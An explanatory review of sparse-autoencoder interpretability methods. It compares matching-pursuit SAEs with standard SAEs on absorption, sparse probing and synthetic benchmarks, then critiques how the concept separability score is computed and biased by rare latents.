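If you store the dot products between all pairs of atoms in a table, updating the scores takes only $p$ multiplications instead of $pm$. The table has about 17 million entries for 4,096 latents, which is easy to store, but it would have a trillion for a million latents. During training, the atoms also change after every batch, so the table would have to be recomputed each time.

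## Whether matching-pursuit features are more monosemantic

MP-SAEs take more computation than standard SAEs, and their latents appear more monosemantic on only some tests. On a small artificial hierarchy, MP-SAE latents matched the true concepts better than those of other SAEs. They did worse on a language model and on a much larger artificial benchmark, even though the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations better. This evidence is all indirect, because none of these studies had a person or a language model describe MP-SAE latents, as the transcoder studies did for transcoder latents.

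### A small tree of concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested MP-SAEs on artificial activations made from 20 known concepts. Eleven were top-level, and three of these had three children each. Every activation contained exactly one top-level concept and at most one of its children, with strengths of around 1.5. Directions on different levels were perpendicular. The researchers varied the dot product between siblings from 0 to 0.9 and compared the MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

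When siblings were perpendicular, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. Their child atoms pointed partly along the parent's direction, so the parent's latent was too low whenever a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it gave siblings negative dot products that the true concepts did not have. The MP-SAE recovered every direction and strength, both when siblings were perpendicular and when their dot product was 0.3, but only partly recovered them at 0.6. At 0.9 every method did badly, and the MP-SAE preserved the separation between levels but not the structure among siblings.

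The failure at 0.9 must come from learning the atoms. These activations meet the conditions of the earlier exact-recovery proof, so matching pursuit with the right atoms would have found the exact code.

That also makes this an easy test for an MP-SAE, and it is easier still because 20 concepts in a 20-dimensional space need no superposition. The comparison was also uneven. The researchers trained the other SAEs to use an average of 1.36 latents per activation, the true number, but let the MP-SAE keep adding latents until almost nothing was left to explain. Training favors absorption because it saves latents, but saving latents gave the MP-SAE little advantage.

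### Digits and images

Costa and colleagues also looked at what the atoms represent in the MP-SAE and four one-step SAEs they trained on MNIST digits, with about ten active latents per image. The MP-SAE's most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes, as did those of most of the other SAEs. But its atoms with the highest average activation looked like clean, complete digits, and its encoder tended to choose these first. In one example, a zero with a stroke inside it, the first two atoms recovered the overall shape and later atoms refined the outline. The ReLU SAE learned mostly whole digits and missed the inner stroke, while the other three SAEs built the zero out of strokes.

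An atom that looks like a complete 3 is easy to interpret, but it may not be monosemantic. Its latent could also fire on 8s, since an 8 contains most of a 3. MNIST images are labeled, so the researchers could have counted how often each latent fired on each digit, but they report only how the atoms look.

The main result on larger vision models is about reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs on the final layer of four models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), using ImageNet's 1.3 million training images and 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. At the same sparsity, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance in all four. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that it finds features a linear encoder can't. However, the encoder could also just be better at fitting activations, whether or not its features match concepts.

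They also measured how much atoms overlap, using the Babel function. For a dictionary with atoms $d_j$, it is

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\; \max_{j \notin S} \sum_{i \in S} |d_i \cdot d_j| ,$$

the largest total overlap between one atom and any $r$ others. With $r = 1$ this is the mutual coherence. MP-SAEs again had more overlap than standard SAEs across the whole dictionary, but they had less among atoms active on the same input. This held for the vision models, for MNIST and for a tiny language model trained on children's stories. So an MP-SAE can keep atoms for similar concepts without using them together. However, matching pursuit tends to avoid overlapping atoms whatever the atoms mean, so this result mostly describes the algorithm.

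The same problem affects a measure of how varied the combinations of active latents are. If $Z$ is the matrix of codes for many inputs and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$, scaled to add up to 1, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big) .$$

If the codes vary equally in $n$ independent directions, their effective rank equals $n$. In the vision experiments, the effective rank kept growing as the MP-SAE used more latents, while for standard SAEs it levelled off. The researchers see this as a sign that the MP-SAE keeps discovering new structure, but latents chosen to fit noise would also keep appearing in new combinations. On the children's-story model, the effective rank rose at first and then fell.

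### Latents shared by images and text

The most interesting positive result concerns vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and captions in one shared space. Standard SAEs trained on that space tend to learn separate latents for the two, even when an image and a caption show the same thing. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measured this with a modality score. For latent $i$, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]} ,$$

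where each expectation is the latent's average activation on that kind of input. A latent that averages 3 on images and 1 on captions scores 0.75.

The researchers trained SAEs with five active latents on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from the COCO dataset. Most scores were near 0 or 1 for standard SAEs, while many were near 0.5 for the MP-SAE, and this held for all four models tested (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2). They attribute this to the first atoms capturing what distinguishes images from captions, which leaves mostly shared content in the residual. Later steps can then choose the same atom for a picture of a zebra and for the words "a zebra in the savannah".

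This would be a gain in monosemanticity if each latent responds to the same concept in images and text, but the modality score doesn't measure that. A latent that fires on pictures of zebras and captions about trains also scores 0.5, and so does one that fits leftover noise in both modalities. Checking this requires testing whether a latent fires on both an image and that image's own caption, which COCO's paired data would allow.

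### A test on Gemma 2 2B

In an informal 2025 experiment, David Chanin compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 latents and 300 million training tokens. Two MP-SAEs stopped adding latents once the residual was small enough, which gave them an L0 of about 85 and 265. A third always took 85 steps. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had the same two L0 values. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) later summarized the MP-SAEs' results as strong reconstruction but poor scores on SAEBench.

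All the MP-SAEs explained more variance than the standard SAEs at the same L0, but they were much slower to train. An MP-SAE with a variable number of steps took about a day on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for a standard SAE, and could take more than 100 hours without a cap on the number of steps. The version fixed at 85 steps trained over three times as fast as the variable one and reconstructed slightly better.

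Chanin then used sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a text is in French, the researcher picks the $k$ latents that best distinguish the two groups and fits a logistic regression to them alone,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_S + b)}} , \qquad |S| = k ,$$

where $z_S$ contains the values of the chosen latents. If French has a latent of its own, accuracy should be high even with $k = 1$. On a collection of more than 100 such tasks, every MP-SAE scored clearly below the standard SAEs, both with 1 latent and with 16.

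A low probing score doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is polysemantic. In a test set of 50 French texts and 50 others, a latent that fires on 40 of the French texts and nothing else gets 90 percent right. A latent that fires on all 50 French texts and 10 of the others gets the same score, though it also responds to something other than French. The probing scores alone don't show whether MP-SAE latents miss part of a concept or respond to other things as well.

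The result is probably not due to chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated SAEBench's tests with different random seeds and found this form of sparse probing the most reliable. On one Gemma Scope SAE, a difference of 0.004 in single-latent accuracy was enough to exceed the noise from rerunning the test. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, a different variant scored highest on the 16-latent test each time. But in the Gemma experiment, three MP-SAEs scored lower than every standard SAE at both values of $k$, which is harder to attribute to chance.

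Even an SAE with random weights, adjusted to the right L0, scored 0.745 on a version of the sparse probing test where the trained SAE scored 0.881. Shuffling the trained SAE's atoms left its score unchanged, because the test uses only the values of the latents, not the directions they contribute.

On the third measure, feature absorption, the MP-SAEs did much worse than the standard SAEs. This was the most surprising result, because the tree experiment had suggested that MP-SAEs should solve absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did best, as expected from their design. Chanin cautioned that his analysis was not rigorous, but concluded that MP-SAEs should not be anyone's first choice for interpreting language models.

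### Why matching pursuit may encourage absorption

The hierarchy that matching pursuit is supposed to handle can also make absorption easy for it. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length one, for "starts with S" and for the rest of what is distinctive about the word "short". Suppose the activation is $p$ on an ordinary S-word and $p + c$ on "short". An honest dictionary contains $p$ and $c$, and "short" uses both latents. An absorbed dictionary contains $p$ and

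$$w = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

On "short", $w$ scores $\sqrt{2}$ and $p$ scores 1. Matching pursuit chooses $w$, which leaves a residual of zero, so the S latent never fires. On an ordinary S-word, $p$ scores 1 and $w$ about 0.71, so the encoder chooses $p$, and the residual is again zero. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs both words exactly and uses one fewer latent on "short". If the encoder has a fixed number of steps, it can use the spare step to reconstruct something else. This lowers the total error, so training favors the absorbed dictionary.

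A tied one-step encoder can't use the absorbed dictionary as easily. If both latents fire on "short" with their own scores, the reconstruction is $2p + c$, which counts the S direction twice. An untied encoder can avoid this by learning the row $p - c$ for the S latent, which gives 0 on "short" and 1 on an ordinary S-word. But if 100 different words each have their own absorbing latent, the row that cancels all of them exactly is $p - c_1 - \dots - c_{100}$. That row is about ten times as long as an atom and amplifies whatever else is in the activation. Matching pursuit's subtraction step produces the same cancellation without needing to learn it.

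This fits Chanin's suggestion that a more expressive encoder is better at exploiting absorption. It would also explain why the MP-SAEs had both better reconstruction and more absorption.

It is less clear whether the absorption score is fair to a sequential encoder. The test uses a linear probe that detects a word's first letter, and finds the latents that normally signal that letter. It then looks for words where the probe still detects the letter but those latents don't signal it, while other active latents contribute in the probe's direction. In an MP-SAE, an inactive latent only means that nothing in its direction was left to explain when the encoder might have selected it. You could argue that the information is still there, in the atom for "short", and that the sequential code should be read as a whole.

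That defence doesn't help someone who uses the S latent to find words that start with S, because they will miss "short" either way. The test therefore measures a real failure, though it might exaggerate the problem for MP-SAEs. Their dictionaries contain more overlapping atoms, so more latents may contribute in the probe's direction by accident. The test also has to identify the right letter latents first, and MP-SAEs are bad at concentrating a concept in a few latents. Chanin could not think of a reason the score would be invalid for MP-SAEs. His later audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault and is not meant to measure overall quality.

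Absorption also differs from polysemanticity. A latent that fires on most S-words and nothing else is monosemantic, though it is an unreliable detector because it misses some S-words. The Gemma experiment is therefore stronger evidence that MP-SAE latents miss instances of a concept than that they mix unrelated concepts.

### Sixteen thousand known features

Artificial data can separate these faults, because every true feature is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger test than the 20-concept tree, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and no two siblings can fire together. The rest are independent of the trees. Common features fire far more often than rare ones, and on average a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. The SAEs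 have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that an SAE for a real language model is always too small to hold every feature.

The researchers trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. They scored the atoms by pairing each atom with a different true direction and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. They scored the latents by treating each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its atom and computing its F1 score. F1 is the closest of these measures to monosemanticity because it is low both when a latent misses its feature and when it fires in the feature's absence.

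MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on the other two measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best latents, although even their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regressions trained on the true labels. The pattern also held in a deeper hierarchy, with two children per feature and trees six levels deep, which should have been the most favorable setting for an encoder designed for hierarchies.

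This benchmark also supports using sparse probing on Gemma. Chanin ran a version of the probing test, predicting whether a known feature was active, on a similar set of artificial SAEs that included seven MP-SAEs. Across the set, single-latent accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with atom quality.

The most revealing experiment reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while holding L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions make features overlap more, which should make reconstruction harder, and it did for every other kind of SAE. The MP-SAEs instead explained more variance as the overlap grew, even though their atoms and F1 scores got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit the noise that superposition creates.

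Chance matches between atoms and leftover noise could explain this. They reduce the error without finding a concept, and the best match between a random residual and 4,096 atoms gets better as the number of dimensions falls:

| Dimensions | Best chance cosine | Error removed in one step | Error removed in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.09 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 768 | 0.13 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 256 | 0.23 | 5% | 41% |

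These figures are for random atoms, and training can produce atoms that fit the leftovers better. Each step that fits an atom to these leftovers makes a latent fire on an input that doesn't contain its concept. This would make latents polysemantic, mostly at low activations, as well as incomplete. A standard encoder gains less from chance matches because it can't detect whether one match has already accounted for another.

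### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies used different tests. MP-SAEs reconstruct well in almost every test, on images, text and artificial data. The vision experiments didn't include sparse probing or absorption, so they don't contradict the results on Gemma. An MP-SAE trained on DINOv2 might do just as badly at recognising labelled concepts.

The two artificial tests contradict each other, but they differ in ways that could matter. The tree had no superposition, so once the encoder found the right concepts, there was no noise left to fit. The tree also had only one top-level concept per activation, whereas the larger benchmark has dozens of features active together. And only the larger benchmark limited the number of latents an MP-SAE could use, which favors absorption. Real language models resemble the larger benchmark in all these respects, so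 it is probably the better guide to how MP-SAEs behave on text.

This test favors standard SAEs, though, because its geometry is close to the one they assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew their feature directions at random and then pushed them apart, so siblings overlap no more than unrelated features do. The test therefore leaves out the strongly overlapping siblings that Park and colleagues reported in language models and that matching pursuit is meant to separate. An MP-SAE might do better on a benchmark of the same size that included them, if the gain from separating them outweighed the harm from its tendency to fit noise.

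The evidence also comes from very few people. The team that introduced MP-SAEs ran the tree, digit and vision experiments, and presented the design as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a superior SAE. Chanin, alone or with one co-author, produced both sets of unfavourable results. The two groups also used different versions of the encoder. The vision experiments limited atoms to a length of at most one, while the Gemma experiment only started them at length one, and in the MP-SAEs with an L0 of 85 they shrank below it. Chanin was unsure whether the shrinkage was a way of gaming the reconstruction loss or a sensible way to avoid superposition noise. Training the same MP-SAE with atoms fixed at length one would help to settle this.

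## How the concept separability score is computed and what moves it

The concept separability score measures how much the distribution of a unit's activations changes from one labelled concept to another, for example between news about sports and news about business. A unit can be a neuron or an SAE latent, so the score can compare a language model with its SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) introduced the score and found that SAE latents separate concepts much better than the model's neurons. Part of the gap in scores may arise because latents fire rarely, since the formula overstates the difference between concepts when it is computed from few activations.

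Fereidouni and colleagues first used a cruder measure. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated the share of listed units that appeared on every list. On a part-of-speech dataset with four classes, this share was about 38 percent for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and about 18 percent for an SAE with 16,000 latents. But a unit can appear on every list and still respond far more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The separability score captures such differences by comparing whole activation distributions.

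### From activations to a score

For one unit and $k$ concepts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each concept $c_i$, estimate the distribution $f_i(x)$ of the unit's activations on inputs with that label.
2. Average the $k$ distributions with equal weight to get a mixture, $M(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i(x)$.
3. Compute the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts:

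$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i), \qquad H(f) = -\sum_x f(x) \log_2 f(x) .$$

4. Take the square root and divide by its largest possible value:

$$D = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}}}{\sqrt{\log_2 k}} .$$

5. If the unit is active for only one concept, set $D = 1$.

The score of a layer is the average of $D$ over all its units.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, the mixture is no more spread out than its parts and $D$ is 0. If the distributions don't overlap, the mixture has $\log_2 k$ bits more entropy than its parts have on average, and $D$ is 1. When all labels are equally likely, the divergence is also how many bits of information the unit's activation provides about the label, so $D^2$ is the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that the activation removes.

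Suppose there are two concepts and you sort activations into two bins, low and high. A unit is low on 90 percent of inputs with concept A and high on 90 percent of inputs with concept B, so its distributions are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. Their equal mixture is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.531, and since $\log_2 2 = 1$, $D = \sqrt{0.531} \approx 0.73$. For a weaker unit with distributions $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, the divergence is 0.029 and $D \approx 0.17$.

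The square root makes weak preferences look larger. The weaker unit scores 0.17 but removes about 3 percent of the uncertainty about the label, and a unit that scores 0.5 removes only a quarter. The square root also magnifies small errors in the divergence, which matters for latents that rarely fire.

### Separable units that are not monosemantic

A unit can score 1 while responding to every concept. For example, a unit that fires at strength 1 on sports, 2 on business, 3 on world news and 4 on science gets this score because its activation distributions for the four concepts don't overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a neuron active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its distributions are clearly distinct. This definition is looser than the usual one, and a person reading the text that activates the unit in this example would probably call it polysemantic.

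The score also depends on the dataset's labels. A latent that fires on goalkeepers and on Olympic ceremonies mixes two concepts, but it scores 1 on a news dataset that labels both "sports". A latent that fires only on commas represents a single concept, but it scores close to 0 because commas are about equally common in all kinds of news. These errors would partly cancel in an average over thousands of latents, but they may not be the same size for every method.

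### The published scores

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 2 2B with four SAEs from Gemma Scope, and to an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with one SAE. All the SAEs use JumpReLU and take the residual stream after the last transformer block as input. Two of the five datasets label words, one by part of speech (4 classes) and the other by type of named entity (7 classes). The other three label whole texts by news topic (AG News, 4 classes), emotion (6 classes) or encyclopaedia category (DBpedia, 14 classes).

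| | Part of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, SAE 16k, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, SAE 16k, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, SAE 65k, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| Gemma, SAE 65k, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
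| DeepSeek, neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek, SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than its model's neurons on every dataset. At a given width, the sparser Gemma SAE always scored higher. The effect of width is harder to isolate because no two SAEs share an L0. The 65k SAE with an L0 of 197 scored lower than the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 on three of the five datasets, so sparsity can outweigh a fourfold difference in width.

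The pattern was less regular in a 2025 preprint, where Fereidouni and colleagues used two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2, instead of the part-of-speech and named-entity datasets. On SST-2, the 16k SAE scored 0.386 but the 65k SAE only 0.219, close to the neurons' 0.183. On IMDB, the score fell by 11.5 percent as L0 went from 48 to 15. They concluded that more sparsity does not always improve separability, but in the final version they replaced both datasets and omitted that conclusion. Scores on AG News also changed between versions, from 0.339 to 0.366 for the neurons and from 0.692 to 0.709 for the sparser 65k SAE, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two SAEs may not mean much.

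### Selective erasure as a check

A high score would be more convincing if it predicted something useful. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore tested it against concept erasure, which tries to make a model fail on one concept without affecting the others. They measured selectivity as

$$\Delta_{\text{Acc}} = (\text{accuracy lost on the target concept}) - (\text{average accuracy lost on the others}) .$$

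They compared five methods. Full masking sets the units most active for the target concept to zero. The other four are partial, reducing activations by different amounts. The researchers' own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, multiplies an activation $x$ by

$$1 - \frac{f_{\text{target}}(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)} ,$$

provided that $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's average for the target. In the earlier example with two concepts, a low activation is nine times as likely under A as under B, so erasing A multiplies it by 0.1. With an activation that is equally likely under both, the factor is 0.5.

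The score correlated more strongly with selectivity for the average of the partial methods ($r = 0.771$) than for full masking ($r = 0.657$). This fits the idea behind the score, since only a partial method can use a unit whose activations overlap for some values and not for others. Full masking can fail completely, as it did on the part-of-speech dataset, where masking latents of the sparser 65k SAE lowered accuracy by 67.6 percentage points on both the target class and the others.

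Averaging the published results of the four partial methods for each dataset and each set of units gives 35 points, which reproduce the 0.771 correlation. Ten of the points come from neurons, which combine low scores with poor erasure. Among the 25 SAE points alone, the correlation is 0.56. It drops to 0.29 when only the four Gemma SAEs are included and each dataset's average is subtracted, so that SAEs are compared only on the same task. With 20 points, a correlation of 0.29 could easily be chance. On the part-of-speech dataset, the SAE with the lowest score allowed the most selective erasure.

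The correlation therefore supports using the score to compare SAEs with neurons, but it is weak evidence that the score can rank one SAE against another. It is not evidence about concepts outside the label sets, because both measurements use the same labels. It also doesn't cover rare latents, because Fereidouni and colleagues excluded from erasure any latent that fired on less than 10 percent of a concept's inputs. Such latents offer too little to intervene on.

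### Counting zeros or leaving them out

An SAE latent is zero on most inputs. Fereidouni and colleagues do not specify whether the distributions $f_i$ include those zeros, and the formula gives very different results depending on whether they do. The values below come from applying the definition to four invented latents on a dataset with four equally common topics.

| Latent | Zeros counted | Zeros left out |
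|---|---|---|
| Fires on every sports text and nothing else | 1 by rule; 0.64 by the formula | 1 by rule |
| Fires on 10% of sports texts and nothing else | 1 by rule; 0.16 by the formula | 1 by rule |
| Fires on 50% of sports texts and 1% of the rest, equally strongly | 0.36 | 0 |
| Fires on every text, at a different strength for each topic | 1 | 1 |

Neither choice is satisfactory. If you leave the zeros out, the score ignores how often a latent fires. The third latent is 50 times as likely to fire on a sports text as on any other, so it is a useful sports detector, but it scores 0 because its strength is the same wherever it fires. If you count the zeros, the special rule can make the score change abruptly. The second latent scores 1, but if it fired on a single business text, the rule would no longer apply and its score would drop to about 0.16.

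The published numbers offer a clue. Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs on which a latent fires. With zeros counted, each firing reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits about the label. Silence also reveals something, but averaged over all inputs it adds at most $p \log_2 e$ bits. Without the special rule, then,

$$D^2 \le p\left(1 + \frac{1}{\ln k}\right) .$$

The sparser 65k SAE has 93 active latents per token out of about 65,000, so the average $p$ is about 0.0014. With four topics, the formula limits the average score to about 0.05, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The published score on AG News is 0.709, which under the formula would require around 19,000 active latents per token.

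So the researchers must have left out the zeros, left out most of the rare latents, or given a large majority of latents a score of 1 under the special rule. Their plots of individual latents suggest that they left out the zeros, since the distributions are roughly bell-shaped and well above zero, though these are selected examples. It is also unclear how the researchers handled latents that never fire on a dataset when computing the average, since these have no distribution.

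### Rare latents score high by chance

The special rule favours latents that fire only a few times. Suppose a latent has no preference among $k$ equally common concepts and fires $n$ times. The first firing falls on some concept, and each later one falls on the same concept with probability $1/k$, so the chance that they all agree is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1} = k^{\,1-n} .$$

A latent that fires only once always scores 1. If firings fell independently and at random across four equally common concepts, a latent that fires twice would score 1 a quarter of the time, and one that fires five times would do so about once in 256 cases. Real firings are less independent than this. A latent for a footballer's surname may fire on several reports of the same match, and those firings provide little more evidence than one would.

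Latents that escape the rule can still score too high, because small samples make identical distributions look different. Return to two concepts and two bins, and take a unit that is equally likely to be low or high whatever the concept. Its true score is 0. Now estimate its distributions from just two firings per concept:

- In one case out of eight, both firings for A fall in one bin and both for B in the other, so $D = 1$.
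- In half of all cases, one concept's firings share a bin and the other's are split, which gives $D \approx 0.56$.
- In the remaining cases, the two estimates match and $D = 0$.

The expected score is about 0.40, compared with the 0.17 that the unit with distributions $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ deserves.

For larger samples, a standard approximation gives the average error. With $N$ firings spread evenly over $k$ concepts and sorted into $B$ bins, the estimated divergence is too high by about

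$$\frac{(B-1)(k-1)}{2N \ln 2} \ \text{bits} .$$

This shrinks as $N$ grows, so it hardly affects neurons, which are active on every input. It affects latents more the wider and sparser the SAE is. AG News has 120,000 training texts. If each contributes one token and the reported L0 values apply, the average number of firings per unit follows directly, and so does the score to expect from a unit with no preference. These estimates use ten bins:

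| | Average firings per unit | Expected score with no preference | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 120,000 | 0.01 | 0.366 |
| SAE 16k, L0 285 | 2,100 | 0.07 | 0.567 |
| SAE 16k, L0 116 | 850 | 0.11 | 0.650 |
| SAE 65k, L0 197 | 360 | 0.16 | 0.626 |
| SAE 65k, L0 93 | 170 | 0.24 | 0.709 |

Apart from two scores in the middle that are in reverse order, the published scores rise as the number of firings falls. The bias may cause this pattern, but sparser SAEs may also really separate concepts better. If every latent fired equally often, the bias would be too small to explain the gap between SAEs and neurons. But some latents fire far more often than others, so many fire much less than the average, and those are the most likely to score 1 because of the bias. The average would be 0.709 if 54 percent of the latents scored 1 and the rest did no better than neurons.

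The choice of bins could make the bias much larger or smaller. For their erasure method, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate distributions from a smoothed histogram with 2,048 bins. Without smoothing, two firings of a rare latent would almost never share a bin, so its score would be close to 1 whatever it responded to. Heavy smoothing would make the distributions overlap and lower the score. The bias would be slight if the researchers computed the separability score only on latents that passed the 10 percent threshold, because a latent that fires on 10 percent of each AG News topic has 12,000 firings. However, they state the threshold only for erasure.

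### What a null score would be

Because of these biases, the right baseline is the null score, not 0. The null score is what the same calculation would give if the latents had learned nothing about the concepts, and there is more than one way to construct such a case.

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control because it needs no new training. Each latent keeps its activations, and therefore its number of firings, but the labels no longer relate to the text. Any score above 0 is then due to small samples or the special rule. Subtracting each latent's shuffled score from its real one would remove much of this bias. This control would not show whether the SAE's training contributed anything, because a latent with an arbitrary direction can still react to the topic of a text.

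*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. On a sparse probing test using the five best latents for each concept, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3 to 8 percent. They were also modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced its activations. A "soft-frozen" version, which allows only small adjustments to the decoder's directions, closely matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

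None of these tests measures concept separability, but they suggest that the null score could be high. Topics differ in many ways that affect a model's activations, so a random direction will often give somewhat different readings for sports and for business. If a threshold let a latent with that direction fire only on the highest readings, it would fire rarely, so its score would have the same upward bias as a trained latent's. Chanin's SAE with random weights also came fairly close to a trained one on sparse probing.

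Fereidouni and colleagues compare SAEs only with neurons. Unlike SAE latents, neurons have directions fixed by the architecture's axes and are active on every input. The increase from 0.366 for neurons to 0.709 for SAEs on AG News therefore combines the benefit of learned directions with the effect of sparsity on the score. Scoring an SAE with random weights and the same width and L0 would separate the two effects, because the difference between its score and 0.709 would be the contribution of training. If it scored 0.65, for example, training would account for only about 0.06 of the increase.

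### Scores that need no labels

Like the concept separability score, the Feature Monosemanticity Score from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) needs labelled concepts, but it measures how well latents classify a concept as you add or remove latents. Two other measures of monosemanticity, both for vision models, need no labels.

The MonoSemanticity Score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A separate image model turns each picture into a vector. A latent's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the pictures that activate it, with more weight on pictures that activate it strongly. A latent that activates only on zebras should score high because pictures of zebras have similar vectors.

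The score depends on the image model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between pictures of 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. Scores for the same latents followed that order, with CLIP always giving the highest. A score of 0.5 can therefore indicate a coherent latent in DINOv3, but in CLIP it is close to the average similarity between pictures.

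Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, compares pictures by the SAE latents that they activate. A latent counts as active on a picture if its value exceeds its average in training. For two pictures with sets of active latents $B_1$ and $B_2$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|} ,$$

and a latent's score is the average over pairs of pictures on which it is active. If one picture activates latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates wings, beaks and sky, they share two latents out of four and their similarity is 0.5.

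Filus and Pokuciński found that the two scores ranked latents similarly on DINOv3, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs, but on CLIP the correlation was as low as 0.22. They also removed the latents most important for recognising a class and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. SAEs with a higher average on either score usually lost more accuracy when only a few latents were removed, but the SAEs also differed in sparsity, which could affect both measurements.

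The Tversky score is based on the assumption that a concept tends to appear in similar surroundings. A latent for the colour red fires on cars, apples and sunsets, so it scores low even though it represents a single concept. The score also depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If the SAE in the two-bird example had three near-identical latents for "beak" instead of one, the pictures would share four of six latents and their similarity would rise to 0.67.

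Neither score gives rare latents the same advantage. If a latent fires on $n$ random pictures, the expected average similarity between them is about the same for $n = 2$ as for $n = 2{,}000$. With few firings the average is noisy but not systematically too high. Filus and Pokuciński give a latent that never fires a score of 0.

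## Why the methods can score differently on concept separability

No published study appears to have measured the concept separability score for a transcoder or an MP-SAE, so we can only predict how they would score. Fereidouni and colleagues report the score only for neurons and for SAEs on the residual stream. Applying the definition to small examples gives several reasons why transcoders and MP-SAEs could score differently from a standard SAE, though the reasons don't all favour the same method.

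### The nearest measurements

The closest test of MP-SAEs is by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. They compared seven methods by sparse probing, all with 12,288 latents, an L0 of about 128 and three random seeds. For language models, they used 113 yes-or-no tasks and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. For vision models, they used six image datasets and AUPRC, which measures how precise a detector remains as it finds more of a class. These are the results for the best single latent, leaving out one method:

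| | Pythia-160M (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (AUROC) | CLIP (AUPRC) | DINOv2 (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

ConSDL is the researchers' own method. The MP-SAE had the lowest score of the seven methods on both language models, which agrees with Chanin's experiment on Gemma 2 2B. It scored near the top on the vision models, and with five latents it was the best on both. The original vision experiments with MP-SAEs didn't include probing, so this is the first good evidence that their latents can recognise labelled concepts in images.

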